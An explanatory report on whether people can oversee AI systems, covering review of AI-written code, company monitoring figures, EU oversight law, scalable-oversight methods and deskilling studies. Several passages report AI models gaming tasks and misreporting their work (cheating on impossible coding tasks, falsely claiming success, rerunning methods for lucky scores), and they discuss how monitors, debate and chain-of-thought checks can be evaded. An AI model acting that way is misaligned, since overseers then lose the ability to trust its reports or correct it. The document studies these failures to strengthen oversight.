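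*On Autopilot?*, another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The larger problem may be the code that nobody reviews, because reviewers don't seem to skimp on the AI-written code they do examine. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

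### What the AI companies report about themselves

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, so thin review at these companies could affect systems that many people rely on. The figures come from the companies, and outsiders cannot yet check most of them.

Anthropic can attribute to Claude more than 80 per cent of the lines of code it was merging into production in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. That share excludes scripts and experimental code, and Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90 per cent or more with those included. The 80 per cent figure does not measure how many of the lines a person read or understood.

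The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. But reviewers have to read those lines whatever their value. If they read everything in 2024 and still worked the same hours at the same speed, they would now get through only an eighth of the code merged. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

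A second measure covers research as well as code. Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of this requires the human to understand the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic compiled these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

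Raj's *AI is now building AI* summarises the figures Anthropic published on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts this way, though the engineers who direct the agents also see some of their work. The published figures don't cover what the other transcripts contain, so they can't be used to judge whether reviewing 50 is enough.

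*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This suggests that people were still contributing to longer tasks. But the figure leaves out failed tasks, and Bodkin and colleagues object that it doesn't separate people who understood the code from people who saw a bad result and asked for another try. A falling rate would also be ambiguous, because people intervene less both when the agent improves and when they stop checking its work. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he "barely" looks at raw code any more.

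### Article 14 and Green's objection

European law tries to secure human oversight by requiring it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include software that assesses whether people are creditworthy. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

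- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through its Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Software development is not on the list, so Article 14 would not apply to the code reviews described above.

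Article 14 sets no minimum time per case. A lender could train its loan officer on automation bias and let her reject the software's decisions, but give her only 90 seconds for each application. A regulator might object that she lacked the "necessary support", but would have no specific time requirement to enforce.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people work with algorithms. He found that people mostly could not do what the policies asked. They struggled to judge an algorithm's quality and to tell when to override it, and their own decisions could introduce new errors and biases. Green argues that these policies may therefore make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame from the agency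 that bought it to the employee who operates it.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public should have a chance to review its case.

Defenders of oversight reply that Green's evidence shows how badly organisations have set up the job, and that they could do it better. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily and may sometimes be impossible, but argue that whether it works depends on staffing, technology and organisation together, including how much time overseers have and who is responsible for what. An employee who can't judge single cases may still be useful if a colleague looks for patterns across thousands of them. In older experiments by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable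 for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

Xie and Cullen (2025) argue in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that regulations assume people already have the capacity to oversee AI and offer no way to develop it. They propose teaching it at every level of education. They have not tested this proposal, and a better-educated reviewer would still have only seven and a half minutes.

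Green objects that policies assume oversight works, and the defenders have shown only that it could. An organisation could answer him by measuring how many faults its reviewers catch at their actual workload. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer suggest what to examine, but few organisations have published such measurements.

### What the remedies cost and what they miss

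An organisation could review fewer items thoroughly instead of skimming them all. Liu and Xu suggest letting AI decide low-risk matters alone, requiring supervision for moderate-risk ones, and leaving the final decision on high-risk ones to people. In the team of five, reviewers could give 20 of the 80 daily pull requests the full 30 minutes and approve the rest without review. If they picked the 20 at random, they would catch 0.4 faults a day, half as many as by skimming everything. At the catch rates assumed earlier, selective review catches more faults than skimming only if the 20 chosen requests contain more than half of all the faults.

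Choosing what to review by risk requires knowing beforehand where the risk lies. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging setting. A reviewer choosing by apparent risk might well have skipped it.

Random samples are better for estimating how common a problem is than for catching rare cases. If a share f of items is bad, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research must explain it to independent experts, at short notice and without an AI's help. If they fail, any release that depends on the work has to wait. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects were poorly understood, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing at least one. The same chance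 would take 90 audits if the share were 5 per cent, and about 4,600 for a flaw in one project per thousand. The method can therefore reveal a general decline in understanding but will probably miss a single disastrous change. It also needs expert auditors, and people who understand their work well can still be wrong about it. No laboratory has yet tried the method.

Teams can make faults less rare by planting some. Airport security services already project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If the team's manager added six faulty pull requests to the daily 80, about one in 11 would be faulty instead of one in 40, and she would learn what share of the planted faults her reviewers catch. The reviewers would have half a minute less for each item, and someone would have to keep the planted faults out of the product. The larger weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of fault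 they have thought of, so a team might catch those and still miss errors peculiar to a new model.

Slowing down is the simplest remedy and probably the most burdensome. To keep 30 minutes for each pull request, the team would have to give up three-quarters of its new output or find four times as many reviewing hours. He and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which companies set targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review alongside their output targets. Even with more time, reviewers' attention could still lapse because faults would remain rare. Releasing each change to a few users first is less burdensome and quickly exposes code that crashes, but it can miss a security hole that no one exploits for months.

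The remedy companies have adopted most readily is AI-assisted triage, in which software reads everything and directs people to what looks doubtful. In a test on past changes, Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so this is a real gain, but the published result doesn't include the number of false alarms, which people would have to spend time dismissing.

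Triage has not removed the pressure on reviewers so far. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but only 13 per cent used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. Most also checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which is a form of review. Developers who used AI for reviewing still struggled with the volume of reviews, possibly because those with the most to review were most likely to adopt it.

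As with deferral, people see the cases that the software keeps only if they also read a random sample of them. This matters most if the software shares a blind spot with the AI that wrote the code. If Anthropic's staff read 50 randomly chosen unescalated transcripts each week, as well as the 50 that now reach them, they would have a 92 per cent chance of coming across a problem that affected one in twenty unescalated transcripts. They would almost certainly miss one that affected one in ten thousand.

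## How people can check systems more capable than themselves

Giving a rushed reviewer more time won't help if the work is beyond her. Suppose a river town asks an AI system to design its flood defences. The town's engineer has months to read the plan, but the AI has combined climate records, soil surveys and simulations in ways she could not have managed herself. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer like her check a stronger system, often with help from other AI systems.

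### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes seconds. Similarly, a mathematician may need years to find a proof, but if she writes it in a formal language, a small program can check every step. The town's engineer can test the AI's simulation software, which she could not have written herself, by running it on past floods and comparing its water levels with the recorded ones. Tests are weaker than proofs, because software that reproduces ten past floods may still get the next one wrong.

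*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answers, and "fuzzy" if they lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. People can recognise a bus in a photograph, for instance, even if they can't define one precisely. The hard ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travelled through an invisible "aether". Physicists abandoned this idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

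Long-range advice is hard to check for another reason. If the AI recommends a barrier instead of moving 300 houses uphill, whether that is good advice depends on the next 50 years of weather, house prices and politics, and nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out. Research judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment proves, can also go wrong for years without anyone noticing. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that research on making very capable AI safe can't rely on later correction, because people may discover the mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

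Training can also leave behind the errors that people are worst at spotting. Suppose 100 of an AI's plans contain a serious error, and reviewers would notice it in 80 of them. Training the AI on the reviewers' verdicts then removes nine-tenths of the errors they notice and none of the others. That leaves 28 plans with a serious error, and reviewers notice it in 8. The AI makes fewer serious errors, but the share that reviewers catch falls from 80 per cent to 29. Bowkis and colleagues give this as one reason to expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to catch than errors in human research.

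### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two copies of an AI system take opposite sides on a question, such as whether a planned flood barrier would hold in a once-in-a-century flood. Each copy makes its case and answers the other's over several rounds. The copy arguing "no" claims that the plan uses only river levels recorded since 1990, and that those years were unusually dry. The other copy replies that the plan includes older records. The engineer judging the debate opens the data file, sees that the records start in 1990, and decides for "no" without having to assess the whole plan. Developers can reward the winning copy in training, which should teach both copies to make claims that hold up when checked.

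Debate works only if the side arguing for the truth has an advantage in persuading the judge. That advantage may disappear if some conclusions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true, or if the two copies cooperate against the judge. Debate is also better suited to claims that depend on a single step. Many practical conclusions depend on a lot of uncertain evidence taken together, so the engineer may have no single fact to look up.

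### Decomposition

With decomposition, the engineer splits a question she can't answer into smaller ones. To judge whether the plan is safe, she asks how much rain could fall in a day, how high the river would then rise, and whether the ground can carry the barrier. If the last question is still too hard, she splits it into how many soil samples the surveyors took, how deep they drilled, and how strong the samples were. AI assistants answer the small questions, and she checks their answers and combines them into a verdict on the plan. In one version, iterated amplification, developers train a new system to reproduce the verdicts a person reaches with such assistants, then use copies of that system as the assistants for harder questions.

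Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with breaking a question into smaller ones. Some of the smaller questions still require judgement, such as how much we can infer about the west bank from a soil sample taken on the east bank. Decomposition is still useful if those questions are easier than the original, but nobody has shown that this is true in alignment research.

The other difficulty arises when the engineer combines the answers. Suppose ten studies all conclude that the barrier is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fatal weakness. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten use the same rainfall model, and there is a 5 per cent chance that this model is badly wrong, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5 per cent. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of scalable oversight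 have no satisfactory way to handle such shared sources of error, which can be hard to find. AI systems that share training data and internal parameters are likely to make them more common.

### AI-assisted critique

In AI-assisted critique, one AI system produces the plan and another lists specific faults in it. For example, the second system might point out that the plan puts the emergency pumps 4 metres above sea level but predicts flood water at 5 metres. The engineer might never have connected two numbers 200 pages apart, but she can check them in a minute. She then decides whether the fault is real and how much it matters. The faults need to be specific because she would have nothing to check if the critique only said that the design was "not robust enough".

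*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) mentions a trade-off in CriticGPT, a model that criticises AI-written answers. If it reports more faults, it may also invent more. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Ratings and chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to put numbers on how oversight changes as the capability gap widens. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past the overseer, and use Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. An overseer with rating G succeeds against a system with rating H with probability

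1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings the overseer succeeds half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind succeeds about 9 per cent of the time.

Each AI model has a rating for general ability and two ratings for each game, one as the overseer and one as the system being overseen. The game ratings rise linearly with general ability between a floor and a ceiling. A slope of 1 means each extra point of general ability adds one point to the game rating.

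People could also use a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities.

Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and 100 points above it in the game, and both slopes are 1. A system with the same general ability as the first overseer would be 400 points weaker in the game than the final system, so the game gives overseers a 300-point advantage over equally capable opponents. If the chain has n equal steps, each overseer is 400/n points below the system it checks in general ability, which reduces its advantage to 300 − 400/n points.

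| Steps | Overseer's advantage at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 167 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |

One intermediate overseer helps because it makes each check much easier. Each additional overseer makes the checks only a little easier and adds another chance to fail. In this example, the overseer's advantage can never exceed 300 points, or an 85 per cent success rate on each check, so a very long chain would almost certainly fail somewhere. Even the best chain in this example fails more than half the time. When the game doesn't favour overseers, a single step appears to be best.

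Engels and colleagues had language models play four games to find realistic slopes. In one, a judge decides between two debaters. In another, an overseer inspects code for a hidden fault. The other two are the party game Mafia, where villagers try to identify a secret enemy, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company. The researchers then estimated that, with a general gap of 400 points, the best chain would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in code inspection and 9.4 per cent in the escape simulation.

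Debate's lead over the other games is weak evidence that it works better, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The change in ratings is more encouraging, because on three of the four sets of debate questions, stronger models made better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. In code inspection, the systems under oversight gained more from general ability than the overseers did, but this was because they produced a working fault more often, not because their faults were harder to spot.

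These figures are a poor basis for forecasting how current AI will perform. The researchers ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, on 14 models no newer than versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models' general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and spanned only 274 points, so the researchers never observed a gap of 400. They also tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains from fitted lines, without accounting for whether one failure makes the next more likely.

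### What human judges did with help

The overseers in those games were language models. Human overseers have their own biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what they already believe. An engineer who knows that the AI is usually right may read its arguments less critically and then find them convincing.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested 192 people on difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a first answer, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. Their accuracy rose from 55 per cent to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by always accepting the model's answer. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options, much like a one-round debate. This group did better than the others when the model was wrong,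 but not significantly better overall.

In a longer second study, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions along with GPT-4's answers, which were also right 75 per cent of the time. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points worth checking in its answer. Those with the list scored 73 per cent, against 74 for the others. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

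Both models are now very old, and most participants were not experts. A better critic might have pointed them to more decisive facts. But the study shows that giving people a sensible list of things to check, and time to check them, may add nothing.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can raise scores without anyone recognising a bad answer, but it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

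Help can also make people's mistakes more like the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, for example on whether an AI agent's plan was safe or a model was lying. It used the most common answer from three people on each item. Some people worked unaided, while others saw three candidate answers with reasons or had an AI split the task into subtasks.

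| | Unaided | Three candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

People did better on the items that the AI got right but corrected far fewer of its errors, so overall accuracy barely changed. An overseer's job is to correct those errors. When detailed plans were unsafe, unaided people recognised the danger 89.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with subtasks.

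The test of decomposition was limited. On one large set of questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks in advance, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own. The comparison was also observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

In research at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues propose that oversight should aim for synergy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to pursue this: giving human raters an AI assistant, or combining ratings that people and the AI make separately.

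Jain and colleagues compared how well human and AI raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the most common human answer was right 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3 per cent and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using human ratings for those sentences and AI ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

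The researchers then compared nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence, they made more mistakes where the AI was wrong. Seeing only search results and quotations from web pages made people more accurate where the AI was right (79.3 per cent, against 71.3 unaided) and no less accurate where it was wrong. Showing arguments for opposite verdicts had no clear effect. Combining the AI's ratings with those of people who saw only the evidence gave an accuracy of 91.3 per cent.

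Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the evidence group worked later than the unaided group and could include people who had already taken part. In a third round, experienced raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people less accurate. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the measured accuracy slightly.

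Even so, this is one of the few cases where people improved on a more accurate AI at a realistic oversight task. The improvement depended on the AI having low confidence in the cases where people could do better. Nobody checked the AI's confident errors, as would happen under any rule that sends people only the low-confidence cases. The finding about evidence is probably more useful, because a rater can check a quotation against the original page, while seeing the AI's verdict encourages her to agree with it.

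### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment researchers may fall behind the systems they study, and one proposal is to have AI agents do a growing share of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier work, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it. A separate program scored the result, the agents shared their findings, and the process continued for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions.

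The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents had not targeted and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the highest score, while the humans could not revise theirs. The agents also did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that people may not be needed even to set the direction on such tasks.

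In one experiment resembling a step in a chain of overseers, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the capability gap between the two models appears much smaller than a 400-point gap, judging by Epoch AI's capabilities index, which rates them at 156 and 158.

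All this research was easy to evaluate because people had already turned each failure into a score. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with work that has no such score, such as judging whether the benchmarks measure what matters and whether the evidence as a whole justifies releasing a model. They argue that agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without intending to sabotage it. The agents' mistakes may be unlike human ones, and reviewers may have far more research to check.

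Models already misreport their work when a task is very hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. People could detect this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they wouldn't know whether an open research question could be solved.

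### Whether people can read a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer can examine these steps as well as the result. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in the chain of thought. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in 1,601 attempts by AI agents, using the agents' chains of thought and actions, and confirmed it in 39 (2.4 per cent). In 26 of those, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance.

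Written reasoning helps only as long as it reflects what the system is doing and people can follow it. A more capable system might rely on concepts no human shares, or reach its answer through steps it doesn't write down. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for others. They suggest improving agents' scores on tests of how well their reasoning reveals what they do. But a test that rewards reasoning for looking innocent could remove the signs of misconduct while the misconduct continues.

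Developers can also require an explanation that is separate from the chain of thought. Each agent in the experiment had to write a short paper on its method before training started and could not change the paper after seeing the result. An AI monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different from the description. This stops an agent from inventing a justification afterwards. However, the methods became more complex as the runs went on, which presumably made the papers harder to follow.

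Bowkis and colleagues suggest another kind of summary, in which an agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these studies by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read, but they would have to trust that a high score means the studies contain what a human reader needs to know.

### Who checks the checkers

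In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating. Critics of scalable oversight object that human control in such arrangements amounts to trusting the checkers. A person may still be able to stop the research, but she would need an AI to tell her there was a reason to do so.

Using a different company's model as the checker helps less than one might hope. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for human–AI pairs. The same data suggest that help from an AI makes people's errors more like the AI's, which is a reason to keep unaided human judgements in the process. Jain and colleagues also argue for keeping people involved, because a mixed team may be harder to fool than either people or AI alone.

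Defenders of scalable oversight reply that people can test the checkers on cases with known answers rather than take them on trust. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such cases. One is work that only experts can judge. The town could ask senior flood engineers to assess several plans, then see whether its own engineer reaches the same verdicts with the AI checker's help. The other is research finished after the checker's training data ended, so the checker can't have learned the outcome.

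If a checker finds all of 300 known faults, people can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of faults of that kind. Tests with known answers can also expose a bad method. Recchia and colleagues, for example, used questions with expert-verified answers to show that GPT-4's research guidance did not help.

People can build these tests only from questions they have already settled. A checker that does well on plans senior engineers understand may still fail on a plan no engineer understands, and nobody would have the correct answer needed to detect the failure. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers can currently test their alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans, and that these methods may not work beyond that level. A good theory of how AI systems apply what they have learned to new tasks could justify more confidence, but researchers don't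 have one yet.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that depends less on the quality of any single checker. Suppose the town lets an AI agent operate its floodgates. Several weaker overseers score each action the agent proposes, and also score a cautious default, such as leaving the gates where they are. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for the default. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

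U − λΔ

where U is the agent's own score for the action and λ sets how cautious it has to be. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not, α is the rate of harm that people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5 per cent and η at 1, λ rises by 0.95 after a harmful action and falls by 0.05 after a harmless one. It therefore stays level only if one action in 20 does harm.

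Overman and Bayati prove that if enough caution eventually prevents harm, the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, whatever situations the agent meets. In their tests, weaker overseers successfully constrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. The overseers don't have to understand the agent's plan or agree on what it should do. But someone has to observe whether each action did harm, and the method tightens control only after harm occurs. It could suit gate movements that occasionally flood a footpath. It would suit the design of the barrier less well, because the first harm observed might be the flood that the town built it to stop.

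## How reliance on AI changes the skills of its overseers

Methods for checking a stronger AI usually treat the overseer's ability as fixed, but working with the AI can change it. A doctor might diagnose 80 per cent of her patients correctly while her AI diagnoses 90 per cent correctly. If the AI takes the routine cases, she gets less practice at diagnosis, so her unaided judgement weakens and she catches fewer of the AI's errors. The hospital then has a reason to give the AI more cases, which reduces her practice further.

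Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of unaided practice. It can happen to an experienced doctor who comes to rely on AI, whereas a trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the ability. Both may also overestimate how much they understand, because their work goes well while they have the AI's help.

If the doctor loses skill, the pair can become less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose her accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the AI's stays at 0.90, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, only the doctor is now right about 70 instead of 80, and only the AI is right about 270 instead of 180. To meet the synergy condition, b/a, her rate of wrong overrides divided by her rate of right ones, must now be below 0.26 instead of 0.44. If she still overrides the AI in 75 per cent of the cases where she should and 25 per cent of those where she shouldn't, she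 corrects about 53 errors and introduces about 68. The pair then gets 885 patients right instead of 915. The AI alone would get 900, so a hospital would have good grounds to stop acting on her overrides.

### Endoscopists after the AI arrived

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to detect adenomas in late 2021. The clinics used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all of them done without AI.

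The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

On days when the AI was on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3 per cent, no higher than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. A clinic that compared its AI days only with its non-AI days from the same period would conclude that the software helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such software in the same way, because doctors in the unaided group were already used to having it.

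The researchers randomised only which days doctors used AI, so the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent could have other causes. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. For more than a third of patients, nobody had recorded why they needed the examination, so the mix of patients may have changed in ways the adjustment missed. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they do most of the inspection. They had no comparison group of clinics that never got the software.

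Margondai and colleagues review published criticisms of the study. One is that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the number did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to distinguish that from chance, which weakens the criticism. More reassuringly, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, though that amounts to only about 90 growths in all.

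Doctors with an average of 28 years' experience also seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide without the AI. That would still make them worse overseers, but more practice might not help.

Research on airline pilots, which Margondai and colleagues also review, suggests that the skills an overseer needs most are also the most at risk. Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

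### Learning with an AI at hand

Researchers can assign learners at random to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it. This design can show whether working with AI affects learners' skills, at least for the kind of learner and the length of time studied.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat window for OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. A third group had only textbooks and other traditional resources. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum in three grades.

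The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that, in practice sessions, students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. When the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base group did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but its users did not keep a similar advantage when they worked alone. A teacher who looked only at the practice sessions would have wrongly concluded that GPT Base helped students learn.

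Programmers learning on the job showed a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, or about 15 percentage points. They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

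The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz, and they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. Losing the ability to debug would do a lot of harm to oversight, whereas forgetting syntax might do little.

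Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people in the AI group had worked.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
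| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The table is a weak basis for advice because the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working. Someone who asks good questions might have learned more in any group. Participants also took the quiz straight after the task, and Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, acknowledges that the experiment doesn't settle whether the gap predicts longer-term skill. The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more damage to learning, because people using them don't have to think about the problem long enough to write a question.

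### Misjudging one's own understanding

The doctor whose accuracy has slipped to 0.70 could still keep the pair more accurate than the AI alone. If she still caught three-quarters of the errors she could correct, she would have to cut her wrong overrides from 25 per cent to about 19 per cent. But she has no reason to do this if she believes she is as accurate as before.

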